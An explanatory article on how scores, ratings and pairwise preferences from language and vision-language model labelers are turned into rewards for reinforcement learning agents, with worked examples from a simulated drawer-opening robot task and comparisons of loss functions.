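# Pairwise preferences and scalar scores from language-model labelers in reinforcement learning

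## How a language model's judgments become a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it gradually changes its behavior to collect more reward. In a board game, the rules supply the reward because they determine who won. For most other tasks, a person has had to write a formula for the reward or judge the agent's behavior. Since about 2023, researchers have also used language models and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text as input, to judge behavior. These models can score one piece of behavior, pick the better of two, or rank several. Only a score could serve directly as a reward, and even scores usually go through another step first.

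### A robot arm and a drawer

In one task from Meta-World, a widely used set of robot exercises, a simulated robot arm has to pull open a drawer. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary for the task. The agent is the program that controls the arm. At each time step it receives a state, which is a description of the situation. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used a state of 39 numbers, covering the position of the gripper, the position and orientation of the objects, and the position of the goal. The agent then outputs an action, which here is four numbers. Three move the gripper through space and the fourth sets the force of its fingers. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in a given state, in practice a neural network. A trajectory is one attempt at the task, with its states, actions and rewards in order. Training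 adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward along a trajectory, with later rewards usually counting slightly less.

The reward is hard to design. Giving the agent 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise is simple, but an untrained arm may take a very long time to open anything, and until then every reward is 0. Benchmark designers therefore write denser formulas that give partial credit for steps like reaching toward an object and grasping it. These formulas take work to write and still go wrong. Meta-World has had two sets of them, and on one task the older set gives about 1,200 for success where the newer one gives 10. McLean and colleagues found that published papers have compared results across the two sets as if they were the same. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated walker on its benchmark's own reward, and the walker received the maximum reward while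 walking on one leg.

### The training loop

Preference-based reinforcement learning does without the formula. It learns a reward from somebody's judgments of the agent's behavior, while the agent is still training. The labeler is whoever gives the judgments, person or model, and a segment is the stretch of behavior that the labeler sees. On the drawer task, Wang and colleagues ran the loop like this:

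1. The arm moves under its current policy. A memory, the replay buffer, keeps each state, action and reward, and a second memory keeps the camera images.
2. Every 4,000 steps, the training program draws 40 pairs of images at random from the second memory. A segment here is a single image; other researchers use short clips or whole trajectories.
3. The labeler, Google's Gemini Pro, receives each pair together with the goal, "to open the drawer", and answers which image comes closer to it. One such query takes two calls to the model, the first to describe and compare the images and the second to turn the description into an answer. If the model finds no difference, the program throws the pair away.
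4. The program fits a reward model to the answers collected so far. This is a small network that takes one image and outputs one number. Fitting raises the number for images that the labeler preferred and lowers it for those it passed over, by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards.
5. The reward model goes back over the whole replay buffer and replaces every stored reward with a fresh one.
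6. The policy trains on the stored experience with its new rewards, using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and the arm goes back to acting.

The maximum budget was 20,000 queries, enough for 500 rounds, or two million steps of the arm.

Gemini's task was easier than it would have been in a real kitchen, because the gripper started close to the drawer and the simulator made the arm transparent so that the images showed only the drawer. Even so, when Wang and colleagues plotted the resulting reward along an expert's run, it was noisy and had many small dips. On the drawer task, it did peak where the drawer was furthest open, and it was good enough to train a successful policy.

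Step 5, replay relabeling, rescores the entire buffer whenever the reward model changes. Suppose that early in training, when the reward model has been trained on only a handful of labels, the arm happens to tug the drawer open by a few centimeters and the model gives that moment a low reward. Many rounds later, the model would give the same moment a high reward. Without relabeling, the buffer would still hold the low one, and an agent that learns from stored experience would keep learning that tugging is bad. Lee and colleagues traced unstable training to this mismatch and used relabeling to correct it. Relabeling significantly improved performance on a task with a simulated four-legged walker and 1,400 queries. It uses no queries, because the small reward model does all the rescoring.

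### Where the loop came from, and why people compared

The basic idea predates its use in deep learning, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the loop in its present form. The labelers were people, mostly contractors, who watched two clips of one or two seconds each and took three to five seconds to choose between them. With 700 of these choices, agents did nearly as well on a set of simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 choices, and the results were more mixed. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, but they had to keep labeling during training. When the researchers collected all the labels for Pong at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

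They used algorithms that learn mainly from fresh experience, which cope better with a changing reward but need far more experience. Lee and colleagues switched to learning from the replay buffer, which is why they needed relabeling. They also added a warm-up phase in which the agent explores a variety of behaviors before labeling begins, since random twitches of an arm give the labeler little to choose between. Wang and colleagues built directly on this system and replaced the human labeler with a vision-language model (VLM). *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) kept the same loop but had the VLM rate one segment at a time, on a scale such as "bad", "average" and "good".

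A score holds more information than a comparison, but Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons because they found these much easier for people to give consistently. Lee and colleagues give the same reason, noting that a person can't reliably put a particular value on a robot's behavior but can say which of two clips is better. In the neighboring field of chatbot training, Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the choice between relative and absolute judgments as the largest decision in collecting the data, and reports that common practice is to train on relative ones.

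A second reason to use comparisons is that exact scores may be harder for a reward model to predict. Much of this research uses a script as the labeler. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) describes a script that adds up the benchmark's own reward over each segment and prefers the larger total. These are called oracle labels, and they are free of error if the benchmark's reward is taken as the truth. Christiano and colleagues also used an oracle to try scores, fitting the reward model to the true total for each segment. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, while neither kind of label was consistently better on Atari. Human inconsistency can't explain the gap on the robotics tasks, since no human took part. They thought the likely cause was that the size of the rewards varied so much that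 exact values were hard to predict.

Either reason may not apply to a language model, so both need testing. A model may not share people's difficulty with scoring consistently, and a prompt that confines scores to the range from 0 to 1 removes at least part of the problem with scale.

### Why a reward model stands in between

The main reason a language model doesn't supply every reward directly is the number of queries it would have to answer. A reinforcement learning agent needs a reward at every step, and Christiano and colleagues pointed out that a person could not feasibly provide them all for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. On the drawer task, the arm takes 4,000 steps between rounds of labeling. If Gemini supplied the reward for each step, it would answer 4,000 queries instead of 40.

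Language models are cheaper than human labelers, but using them can still be expensive and slow. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a VLM to compare robot behaviors, describes the cost of each query as high enough to make the approach impractical unless queries are chosen carefully. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) reports timings for a related job, judging videos from a model that simulates robots. A large judge took about 45 seconds to evaluate 16 videos one at a time, and about 12 seconds when it ran four in parallel. A small reward model trained to imitate the judge took about 0.32 seconds. Over 1,000 training steps, that comes to between three and thirteen hours for the judge and a little over five minutes for the small model. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) avoids the delay by running the VLM in the background. The VLM's scores influence which stored clips the agent learns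 from, and training continues with an average score for any clip the VLM hasn't scored yet.

A reward model would also be needed even with unlimited money for labeling, because a judgment such as "the second image is better" compares two images without assigning a reward to either. The agent needs a number for each state it reaches, including states that no labeler saw, and a network fitted to many comparisons supplies one.

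When the labeler gives scores, training a reward network is optional. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used the labeler's answers directly as the agent's reward. Their agents played short text games, such as deciding whether to accept a proposed split of a sum of money. GPT-3 received a description of how the episode ended and answered whether it met the user's objective, and a small program converted the answer to 1 or 0. The money-splitting game lasts a single step, and because access to GPT-3 was limited, they collected its answers to 50 test proposals in a batch and reused them as the reward. Reusing a small batch of answers this way would not work for a robot arm that passes through thousands of slightly different states an hour.

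*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) makes the best case for the direct route. Its agent is also a language model, and the labeler scores each reply from 1 to 10. The rescaled score becomes the reward. The paper argues that a reward model goes "stale" because it learned from the agent's earlier behavior, which has since changed. The drawer loop deals with this by returning to the labeler every 4,000 steps.

Researchers must choose which kind of label to ask for and whether to train a reward model on the labels, and experiments don't always separate these two choices. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared scores given directly to the agent with preferences used to train a reward model, so both choices varied at once. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model of the same design on each kind of label, which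 comes closer to testing the label itself.

### The same images, labeled three ways

Suppose the labeler has two images from the drawer task: image A, where the drawer is shut, and image B, where it is about halfway open. The answers below are invented, but they have the form a VLM would return.

| Kind of label | What the labeler sees | Answer | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | A and B, in separate queries | 0 for A, 0.5 for B | The reward model learns to predict the number, or the agent receives it directly |
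| Pairwise preference | A and B together | B | The reward model learns to give B a higher reward than A |
| Ranking | A, B and a third image C, with the drawer fully open | C, then B, then A | The reward model learns rewards that fit the whole order |

A rating is a coarser score, here "bad" for A and "average" for B. Scores and ratings place B somewhere between failure and success, while the preference would be the same even if B showed the drawer open by only a finger's width. But a score is useful only if the labeler also gives 0.5 to the next half-open drawer it sees, and a preference doesn't require that consistency. The ranking provides three preferences (C over B, C over A, B over A) from a single query. A program can split it into those pairs or fit the whole order at once with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to lists.

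Segments can be text as well as pictures. *Motif* (2023) used the language model Llama 2 to compare messages from a computer game. When one message mentioned a staircase and the other read "It's solid stone", the model associated the staircase with progress. It showed no preference between the message about stone and an empty one.

### Four recurring test beds

Most of the experiments take place in one of four environments.

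- *Meta-World* (2019) introduced 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, the drawer among them.
- ALFRED, by Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019), puts an agent in simulated rooms, where it sees through its own camera and follows written instructions for household jobs such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker.
- MiniWob, along with its extension MiniWoB++, is a collection of small simulated web pages on which, as *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) describes them, the tasks run from clicking a button to completing a form, with a positive reward only for success.
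- NetHack is a dungeon game played in a text terminal, which Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, turned into a research environment with newly generated levels in each game; a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps, according to *BALROG* (2024).

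## Asking for a score and training on it

Researchers can give scores directly to the agent as rewards or use them to train a reward model. Ratings such as "bad" or "good" need a reward model designed for them. The prompts for these methods differ mainly in how much detail they include about what each answer means.

### Passing the number straight to the agent

Klissarov and colleagues asked the labeler for a number from 0 to 5 in four environments. In Meta-World, they used PaliGemma, a small VLM, and asked it a single question that began "From 0 to 5, how much does the image achieve" and ended with the task. In MiniWob, NetHack and the word game Wordle, which produce text, they used Llama 3 and asked it to analyze the situation and then give a number that rises with progress toward the goal. For NetHack and Wordle, they also asked it to set out what it knew about the game, and the NetHack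 prompt mentioned killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs as ways to raise the score. The agent received no reward other than the labeler's number.

These prompts specify which end of the scale is good but don't define a 2 or a 4, so the labeler could give the same half-open drawer either score.

Scores like these are answers to a question. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2024) instead uses similarity scores from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Each score measures how similar CLIP's encoding of a camera image is to its encoding of a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

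### Averaging over the model's probabilities

Before a language model outputs a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token it could output. Asked to score a segment from 1 to 10, it might give probability 0.5 to the token "6", 0.3 to "7" and 0.2 to "8". A program that takes the likeliest token records a 6. The probability-weighted score uses all three:

0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.7

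If some of the probability falls on tokens that aren't scores, the program first rescales the rest to add up to 1. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* uses this calculation for its scores from 1 to 10.

The weighted average can separate segments that would tie if each were scored by its most likely token. Suppose the model assigns a second segment probabilities of 0.4 for "5", 0.5 for "6" and 0.1 for "7". The most likely token is again "6", but the weighted average is 5.7. Using the average also removes the randomness of drawing one token from the distribution.

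The method needs access to the token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. Averaging can also hide a split in those probabilities. If a model puts half its probability on 2 and half on 10, the weighted score is 6, even though the model gave 6 no probability. And if the model writes an analysis before the score, as Llama 3 did for Klissarov and colleagues, the probabilities depend on that analysis. A different analysis of the same segment could shift all of them, and averaging out this variation would require repeated queries.

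### Fitting a reward model to the numbers

Wang and colleagues built a version of their drawer system that trains on scores. The prompt asks Gemini what the image shows and what score it deserves from 0 to 1, where 1 means the goal is achieved. It doesn't define the scores in between. As with pairs, a second call extracts the answer from Gemini's response, giving −1 if the response expresses uncertainty.

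The reward model then learns to predict the scores by regression. Training minimizes the mean squared error, which is the average of (predicted score − Gemini's score)² over the labeled images. Squared error helps when Gemini scores similar images inconsistently, because the best single prediction for them is their average score. If Gemini gives some half-open drawers 0.4 and others 0.6, the network learns to predict about 0.5.

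The same property causes trouble when most of the scores are 0. Suppose that 95 out of 100 images score 0 and five score 1. A network that predicts the average, 0.05, for every image has a mean squared error of only 0.0475. Identifying the five successful images would reduce the error to 0, but a random batch of 20 images contains only one of them on average, so most training examples push the network's prediction toward 0. If every image so far has scored 0, predicting 0 every time gives no error.

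Wang and colleagues seem to have run into this on the drawer task. The learned reward stayed at zero throughout an expert's run in which the drawer opens fully. They thought the likely cause was that Gemini had given most images a 0 during training. A collapse like this could sustain itself. When every action earns the same reward, training doesn't teach the arm to touch the drawer, so the next batch of images will again show mostly shut drawers.

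Probability-weighted scores might help. On a scale from 0 to 5, if the labeler puts probability 0.9 on "0" and 0.1 on "1" for an image, the image would score 0.1 instead of 0. This gives the network some variation to fit, but differences that small could also be noise.

### Asking for a rating

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed a way to train on ratings from human labelers. They argue that a person can use ratings to report that two attempts are both poor, while a comparison only lets them choose the better one.

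They also had twenty people who were new to the simulated robots spend 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons. The participants gave about 14 ratings a minute against 8.7 comparisons, and tended to describe rating as less demanding. This counts against the usual view that comparisons are easier for people, but the rating scale had only two levels, which makes rating about as easy as it can be.

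Luu and colleagues used Gemini as the labeler for this method. For Meta-World, they first prompt it to analyze the image, focusing on the object that matters for the task, and then give it a list of levels and ask it to choose one. When the drawer was slightly open, Gemini's analysis described the task as partially complete, and it chose "average".

For the household tasks in ALFRED, a segment is a series of images with the names of the actions between them, and Gemini rates every action in one reply. This prompt defines all three levels. "Bad" means the task is not completed, and "good" means it is. "Average" covers partial completion and any step Gemini judges critical, such as the target object coming into view. In one run, the agent had to take a mug from a coffee maker. Gemini rated the first ten actions "bad". It rated the next action, looking down at the coffee maker, "average" and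 the last, picking up the mug, "good".

The middle level gives the agent partial credit. On tasks that involved picking up or placing an object, agents trained on these ratings did better than agents trained on the benchmark's own reward, which is given only for success.

### From a rating to a reward

A program could code "bad", "average" and "good" as 0, 1 and 2 and use regression, but that would assume that "average" lies exactly halfway between the other two. White and colleagues let the data decide where each level begins and ends:

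1. The reward model gives a reward r to each step of a segment. The segment's return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. For a single image, the return is just one reward.
2. The program normalizes the return so that it lies between 0 and 1: R = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return), with the lowest and highest taken over all the rated segments.
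3. It sets the class boundaries, which run from B₀ = 0 to Bₙ = 1 for n levels. To do this, it sorts the segments by R and places the boundaries so that each interval holds as many segments as the labeler assigned to that level. Suppose the labeler rated five segments "bad", three "average" and two "good". Then B₁ goes midway between the fifth and sixth values of R, and B₂ midway between the eighth and ninth. If those values are 0.28 and 0.32, and 0.66 and 0.74, the boundaries are 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.
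4. It computes the probability that the labeler would give the segment rating i, counting from 0:

   Q(i) = exp[−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)] / Σⱼ exp[−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁)]

The product (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁) is negative when R lies inside the interval and positive when it lies outside, so the interval that contains R gets the highest probability.
5. It compares these probabilities with the labeler's ratings using the cross-entropy loss, L = −Σ Σᵢ μ(i) log Q(i). The outer sum runs over the segments, and μ(i) is 1 for the rating the labeler gave and 0 for the others, so each segment adds −log Q of its own rating. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this total.

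Step 3 matches only the number of segments at each level, so a segment that the labeler rated "bad" may still have a high R. The loss in step 5 pushes that R down.

With boundaries at 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, a segment with R = 0.8 works out like this:

| Rating | Interval | (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁) | Probability if k = 1 | Probability if k = 30 | Cross-entropy loss if the labeler gave this rating (k = 30) |
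|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 25% | 0.0003% | 12.7 |
| Average | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 36% | 11% | 2.2 |
| Good | 0.7 to 1 | 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02 | 39% | 89% | 0.12 |

The scale factor k makes a large difference. White and colleagues describe it as a setting for how noisy the labels are, and they illustrate the formula with five levels and k = 30. Luu and colleagues print the formula without k, which is equivalent to k = 1. With that value, "good" is barely more likely than "average" in the example above, and even a segment with R = 1 has only a 43% chance of a "good" rating. But Luu and colleagues built on White and colleagues' code, so their experiments may have used a larger k.

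*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) criticizes the cross-entropy loss for ignoring the order of the levels, since a 3 should count as closer to a 4 than to a 1. This criticism holds for cross-entropy in general but applies less to this model, because all the probabilities depend on where R falls along a single line. In the table, the loss is 2.2 for a rating of "average", which is one level off, and 12.7 for "bad", which is two levels off.

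*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) objects that the loss pulls all segments with the same rating toward the midpoint of their interval, even though some good attempts are better than others. This is roughly right for the middle ratings, but the loss pulls segments with the top and bottom ratings toward the ends of the scale. With k = 30, the probability of "good" rises from 89% at R = 0.8 to 96% at the midpoint of 0.85, and to 99.8% at R = 1. In both cases, the loss favors equal returns for segments that may differ in quality. White and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their reward less refined, and suggest following up with comparisons once ratings have given the agent a good start.

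### When almost every rating is "bad"

Luu and colleagues found that this method was unstable on the drawer task even when Gemini's ratings were reasonable. An untrained arm rarely moves the drawer, so nearly all early ratings are "bad". White and colleagues had already warned that unbalanced ratings could harm learning. The problem may be worse in Luu and colleagues' version, which normalizes returns and sets boundaries within each training batch instead of over all rated segments.

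If every image in a batch is rated "bad", the interval for "bad" has to cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Normalization still stretches the returns to fill that range, so one of the images of a shut drawer gets R = 1. Nothing in the batch shows what a better image looks like. After many such batches, the reward model tends to predict "bad" for everything, and the agent does about as poorly as it did with the failed regression.

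Their first repair is stratified sampling, which draws images from each level separately so that every batch includes all the levels. They also weight the loss by how often each level occurs, so that the many "bad" ratings don't outweigh the few "good" ones. Both repairs need some images rated better than "bad". To ensure this in ALFRED, Luu and colleagues put three human demonstrations of each task into the replay buffer and used about 1,000 of the 1,500 queries before the agent started practicing.

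Another difficulty is that some of Gemini's ratings are wrong, and cross-entropy gives a large loss when the reward model assigns a wrong rating low probability. Luu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the mean absolute error, which adds up the gaps between the label μ and the predicted probabilities Q: Σᵢ |μ(i) − Q(i)|. Because the probabilities sum to 1, this equals 2 × (1 − Q of the given rating), which is at most 2.

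Suppose the earlier segment with R = 0.8 really is good, and k = 30. If Gemini rates it "bad", the cross-entropy loss is about 110 times as large as it would be for the correct rating. The mean absolute error is 2.0 for the wrong rating and 0.22 for the correct one, so it is only about nine times as large.

The drawback of this robustness is that the mean absolute error barely changes the reward model when the model gives a rating almost no probability, whether the rating is a mistake or a rare, correct "good". The new loss also discards much of the information about order. For the same segment, the loss is 1.8 for a rating of "average" and 2.0 for "bad", whereas cross-entropy kept the two far apart.

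### What the repairs contributed

Luu and colleagues tested the repairs by removing them in turn on three Meta-World tasks: opening a drawer, sweeping a puck into a hole and getting a soccer ball into a goal. All the repairs helped, and the mean absolute error made the largest difference. The measures against imbalance helped most with the drawer and the puck. The team always switched stratified sampling and class weights on or off together, so their separate effects are unknown. Each version had three training runs, with ten attempts at the task per evaluation, which is enough to show only large differences.

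They also tried label smoothing, a common way to handle wrong labels. It keeps the cross-entropy loss but softens the label. In their version, a rating of "good" changes from 100% "good" to 93.3% "good" and 3.3% for each of the other two levels. It didn't work on the drawer task, the only one they tried it on. They suggest that smoothing requires a good estimate of how many labels are wrong, which is hard to make for a VLM. In the worked example, smoothing lowers the loss for the mistaken "bad" only from 12.7 to 11.9, so another possible reason is that it does little about large mistakes.

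The mean absolute error helped much less with pairwise preferences. When Luu and colleagues added it to Wang and colleagues' pairwise system, results improved only slightly. They took this as a sign that ambiguous pairs harmed the system more than wrong labels did.

The complete method beat pairwise labels on most of the simulated tasks, and it also worked on a real robot arm. For each of three tasks, the researchers recorded 50 demonstrations by remote control and had Gemini rate them. The robot learned from these recordings alone and opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% when it learned from a reward given only at the end of each demonstration and 23% when it imitated the demonstrations.

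### How many levels to offer

More rating levels can carry more information, but only if the labeler uses them consistently. Luu and colleagues had Gemini rate two tasks using two, three or four levels. Four levels did worst on both tasks. Two worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, and three worked best for opening a drawer. The researchers attribute this difference to the fact that a puck is either in the hole or not, while a drawer can be partly open.

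They also had Gemini rate the same expert run on the drawer task ten times. Some ratings changed between repeats, even with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Three levels gave the steadiest ratings, which mostly rose as the drawer opened. With two levels, Gemini sometimes rated a fully open drawer "bad", and with four it occasionally chose "bad" or even "very bad". Luu and colleagues recommend running a check like this before settling on the number of levels for a new task. It takes much less computation than training an agent with each option, but it needs an example of the task done well.

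Human ratings show a similar pattern. A member of White and colleagues' team rated a simulated running robot on scales with two to eight levels. Three to seven levels worked better than two or eight. They thought a person struggles to attach a clear meaning to each of eight levels.

But inconsistent labeling can't be the whole explanation. White and colleagues also used a script that gave error-free ratings. More rating levels improved results with a simulated walker, but two or three worked best with a four-legged robot. They suspected this was because the script divided the reward into equal steps.

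Part of the sensitivity to the number of rating levels comes from the loss. Kharyal and colleagues varied that number on a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, again with scripted ratings. Results depended strongly on the number of levels with White and colleagues' loss, but stayed about the same with the loss Kharyal and colleagues proposed.

Their loss doesn't use boundaries. The program draws one trajectory from each level, which keeps the levels balanced, as in stratified sampling. It ranks the trajectories by predicted return, starting from 0 for the lowest, and computes the mean squared difference between their ranks and ratings. Suppose the ratings are 0 for "bad", 1 for "average" and 2 for "good", and the reward model ranks the "average" trajectory below the "bad" one. Two trajectories are then one place off, and the loss is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.67.

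Ordinary ranks are whole numbers, so a small change in the reward model usually leaves the loss unchanged and provides no gradient for training. Kharyal and colleagues therefore use "soft" ranks, which change gradually. For example, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 get soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 instead of 1, 0 and 2. They prove that, if the ratings contain no errors, the reward models that minimize this loss are exactly those that give every higher-rated trajectory a higher return than every lower-rated one. Returns can differ freely among trajectories with the same rating.

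The new loss was also more robust to rating errors. On a double-pendulum balancing task, Kharyal and colleagues moved a share of the scripted ratings up or down by one level. With 80% of the ratings altered, their loss did about as well as White and colleagues' loss with 10% altered. This is because squared error fits the average rating, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out as long as better trajectories still get higher ratings on average.

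Their ratings came from scripts and eight people, and a VLM may make different kinds of mistakes. When Gemini rated an open drawer "very bad" on a four-level scale, it was off by three levels instead of one. If it regularly makes that mistake for a certain kind of image, more ratings of the same kind won't cancel it out.

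## Asking which of two behaviors is better

A pairwise preference doesn't depend on the labeler using a scale consistently, but each answer carries little information, so the program has to infer the rewards from many choices.

### Two prompts for each pair

Wang and colleagues used the same prompts for all seven tasks and changed only the description of the goal. The two images in a query can come from different attempts and from any point in each attempt.

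The first prompt shows Gemini both images and asks what is in each one and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The second prompt contains no images. It repeats the questions and Gemini's free-text answers, then asks for a single line: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if the analysis is inconclusive or there is no difference. A model without vision could handle this second step, but Gemini does both.

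The description of the goal affects how many pairs the labeler can rank. In a task of sweeping a cube into a hole, the goal was "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole". By that goal, an image with the cube 5 centimeters from the hole is better than one with the cube 10 centimeters away. If the goal were only to have the cube in the hole, the two images would tie.

Wang and colleagues also tried a single prompt containing the same questions followed by a request for the label. Agents trained on these labels did worse on three of the four tasks tested. But the single prompt calls for a one-line reply, which leaves Gemini little room to write an analysis, so the loss of either the written analysis or the second call could explain the difference.

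Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, get both the analysis and the label from a single call instead of two. Their VLM first names what the two images have in common, then describes the differences that matter for the goal, and finishes with "the answer is" and the label. A program extracts the label from the end of the text. They expected the single call to reduce accuracy somewhat, but the way they use the labels tolerates errors better than most.

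### The Bradley-Terry model

Take image A, with the drawer shut, and image B, with the drawer halfway open. If the reward model currently gives them rewards r(A) and r(B), the Bradley-Terry model turns those rewards into a probability that the labeler prefers B:

P(B over A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(B) − r(A)]))

The loss for a pair is the negative log of the predicted probability of the labeler's answer. If r(B) is 1.2 and r(A) is 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the labeler prefers B is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 0.69. If the labeler chooses B, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If it chooses A, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17.

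Training then changes the two rewards to reduce the loss. The gradient on each reward has a size equal to the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the labeler did not choose. If the labeler chose B, this is 0.31, and the gap between the rewards widens a little. If it chose A, this is 0.69, and the gap narrows more strongly. A pair has almost no effect when the labeler gives an answer that the model already predicted with 99% confidence.

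When a segment has several steps, the formula replaces r(A) and r(B) with the summed rewards of each segment. The labeler gives one answer for the whole segment, so the reward model can learn which steps to credit only by fitting many overlapping segments.

The size of a reward gap reflects how reliably the labeler picks one segment over the other, not how much better that segment is. If the labeler chooses B in 69% of similar pairs, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.8, and if it chooses B in 99% of them, at a gap of 4.6. If a VLM always notices when a drawer is two centimeters further open, the loss would push those two rewards apart as strongly as the rewards for a shut drawer and an open one. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, therefore treats rewards learned this way as meaningful only as an ordering, and only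 for items like those compared in training.

Wang and colleagues limit the gap by passing the reward model's output through the tanh function, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. For single images, the gap can then be at most 2 and the probability at most 0.88. This also caps the loss from a wrong label at about 2.1.

### Only differences between rewards count

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves every preference probability unchanged, as Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his book on training with human feedback. For example, rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 fit the labels exactly as well as rewards of 0.2 and −0.6. This also holds for comparisons of longer segments if both segments have the same number of steps.

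If every attempt lasts the same number of steps, adding a constant to each reward changes every total by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. If an attempt can end early, the constant can change which policy is best. Suppose the arm earns 0.4 for each step before the drawer opens and 1.2 for the step that opens it, which ends the attempt. If it takes ten steps to reach the drawer and then opens it, it collects 5.2. If it hovers in front of the drawer for 100 steps, it collects 40. Subtracting 1 from every reward gives a reward function that the preferences support equally well, but now opening the drawer gives −5.8 and hovering gives −60, so the arm does better by opening the drawer quickly.

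Müller and Kudenko avoid this problem by paying the agent for changes in the learned reward. They assume that the environment itself gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and use the preference-trained model to guide the agent toward that success. The model's output becomes a potential Φ, an estimate of how close a state is to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives the environment's reward plus

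γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Take γ = 1 and let the potential be 0.2 at the start and 0.6 just in front of the drawer. Approaching the drawer pays 0.4, backing away costs 0.4, and hovering pays nothing. The potential of any final state is set to 0, so opening the drawer pays 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The total for a successful attempt is 0.8 whatever route the arm took, and the total for a failed one is −0.2.

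Because the potentials cancel out along the way, the best policies are the same as under the environment's own reward, even if the potential is badly wrong, though mistaken labels can slow learning. Müller and Kudenko could therefore use small VLMs and a single call per label. They also keep the potential between 0 and 0.9, so that the final, successful step always earns a reward of at least 0.1 and the agent has a reason to take it. The method doesn't help when nothing in the environment can detect success, a case that Wang and colleagues' system can handle.

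### When the labeler has no preference

Wang and colleagues discard every pair labeled −1. Klissarov and colleagues keep these pairs and assign half a label to each option. The loss for such a pair is −½ log P(A over B) − ½ log P(B over A), which is lowest when the two rewards are equal, so a tie counts as evidence that the two segments deserve the same reward.

The same idea extends to graded answers such as "slightly better". Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, replace the all-or-nothing label with a target probability z:

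loss = −z log P(B over A) − (1 − z) log P(A over B)

A clear preference for B has z = 1, a slight preference might have z = 0.75, and a tie has z = 0.5. With the earlier rewards of 1.2 for B and 0.4 for A, the options compare as follows:

| Labeler's answer | Target z | Loss | Gap r(B) − r(A) that minimizes the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is better | 1 | 0.37 | As large as possible |
| B is slightly better | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.10 |
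| No preference, split evenly | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0 |
| No preference, discarded | None | None | The pair has no effect |
| A is better | 0 | 1.17 | As far below 0 as possible |

A slight preference therefore stops pushing the rewards apart once the gap reaches 1.10. For its Llama 2 chatbot models, Meta instead used a margin loss. As Lambert describes it, this loss subtracts a margin from the gap before computing the probability, so a strong preference requires a wider gap than a weak one. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it brought little improvement. Lambert reports that the usual practice is still to reduce graded answers to "better" and "worse".

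The evidence on whether to keep ties is mixed. In favor of discarding them is an experiment by Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*. Their method, PLARE, trains a policy directly on Gemini's preferences. They trained it with and without the ties on four Meta-World tasks:

| Task | Share of ties | Success with ties | Success without ties |
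|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 3% | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| Sweeping into a hole | 11% | 62.0% | 65.5% |
| Sliding a plate | 36% | 51.1% | 56.3% |
| Opening a safe door | 10% | 69.5% | 70.9% |

Discarding ties helped every time, and it helped most on sliding a plate, the task with the most ties. Only that gain is larger than the reported spread between the four training runs.

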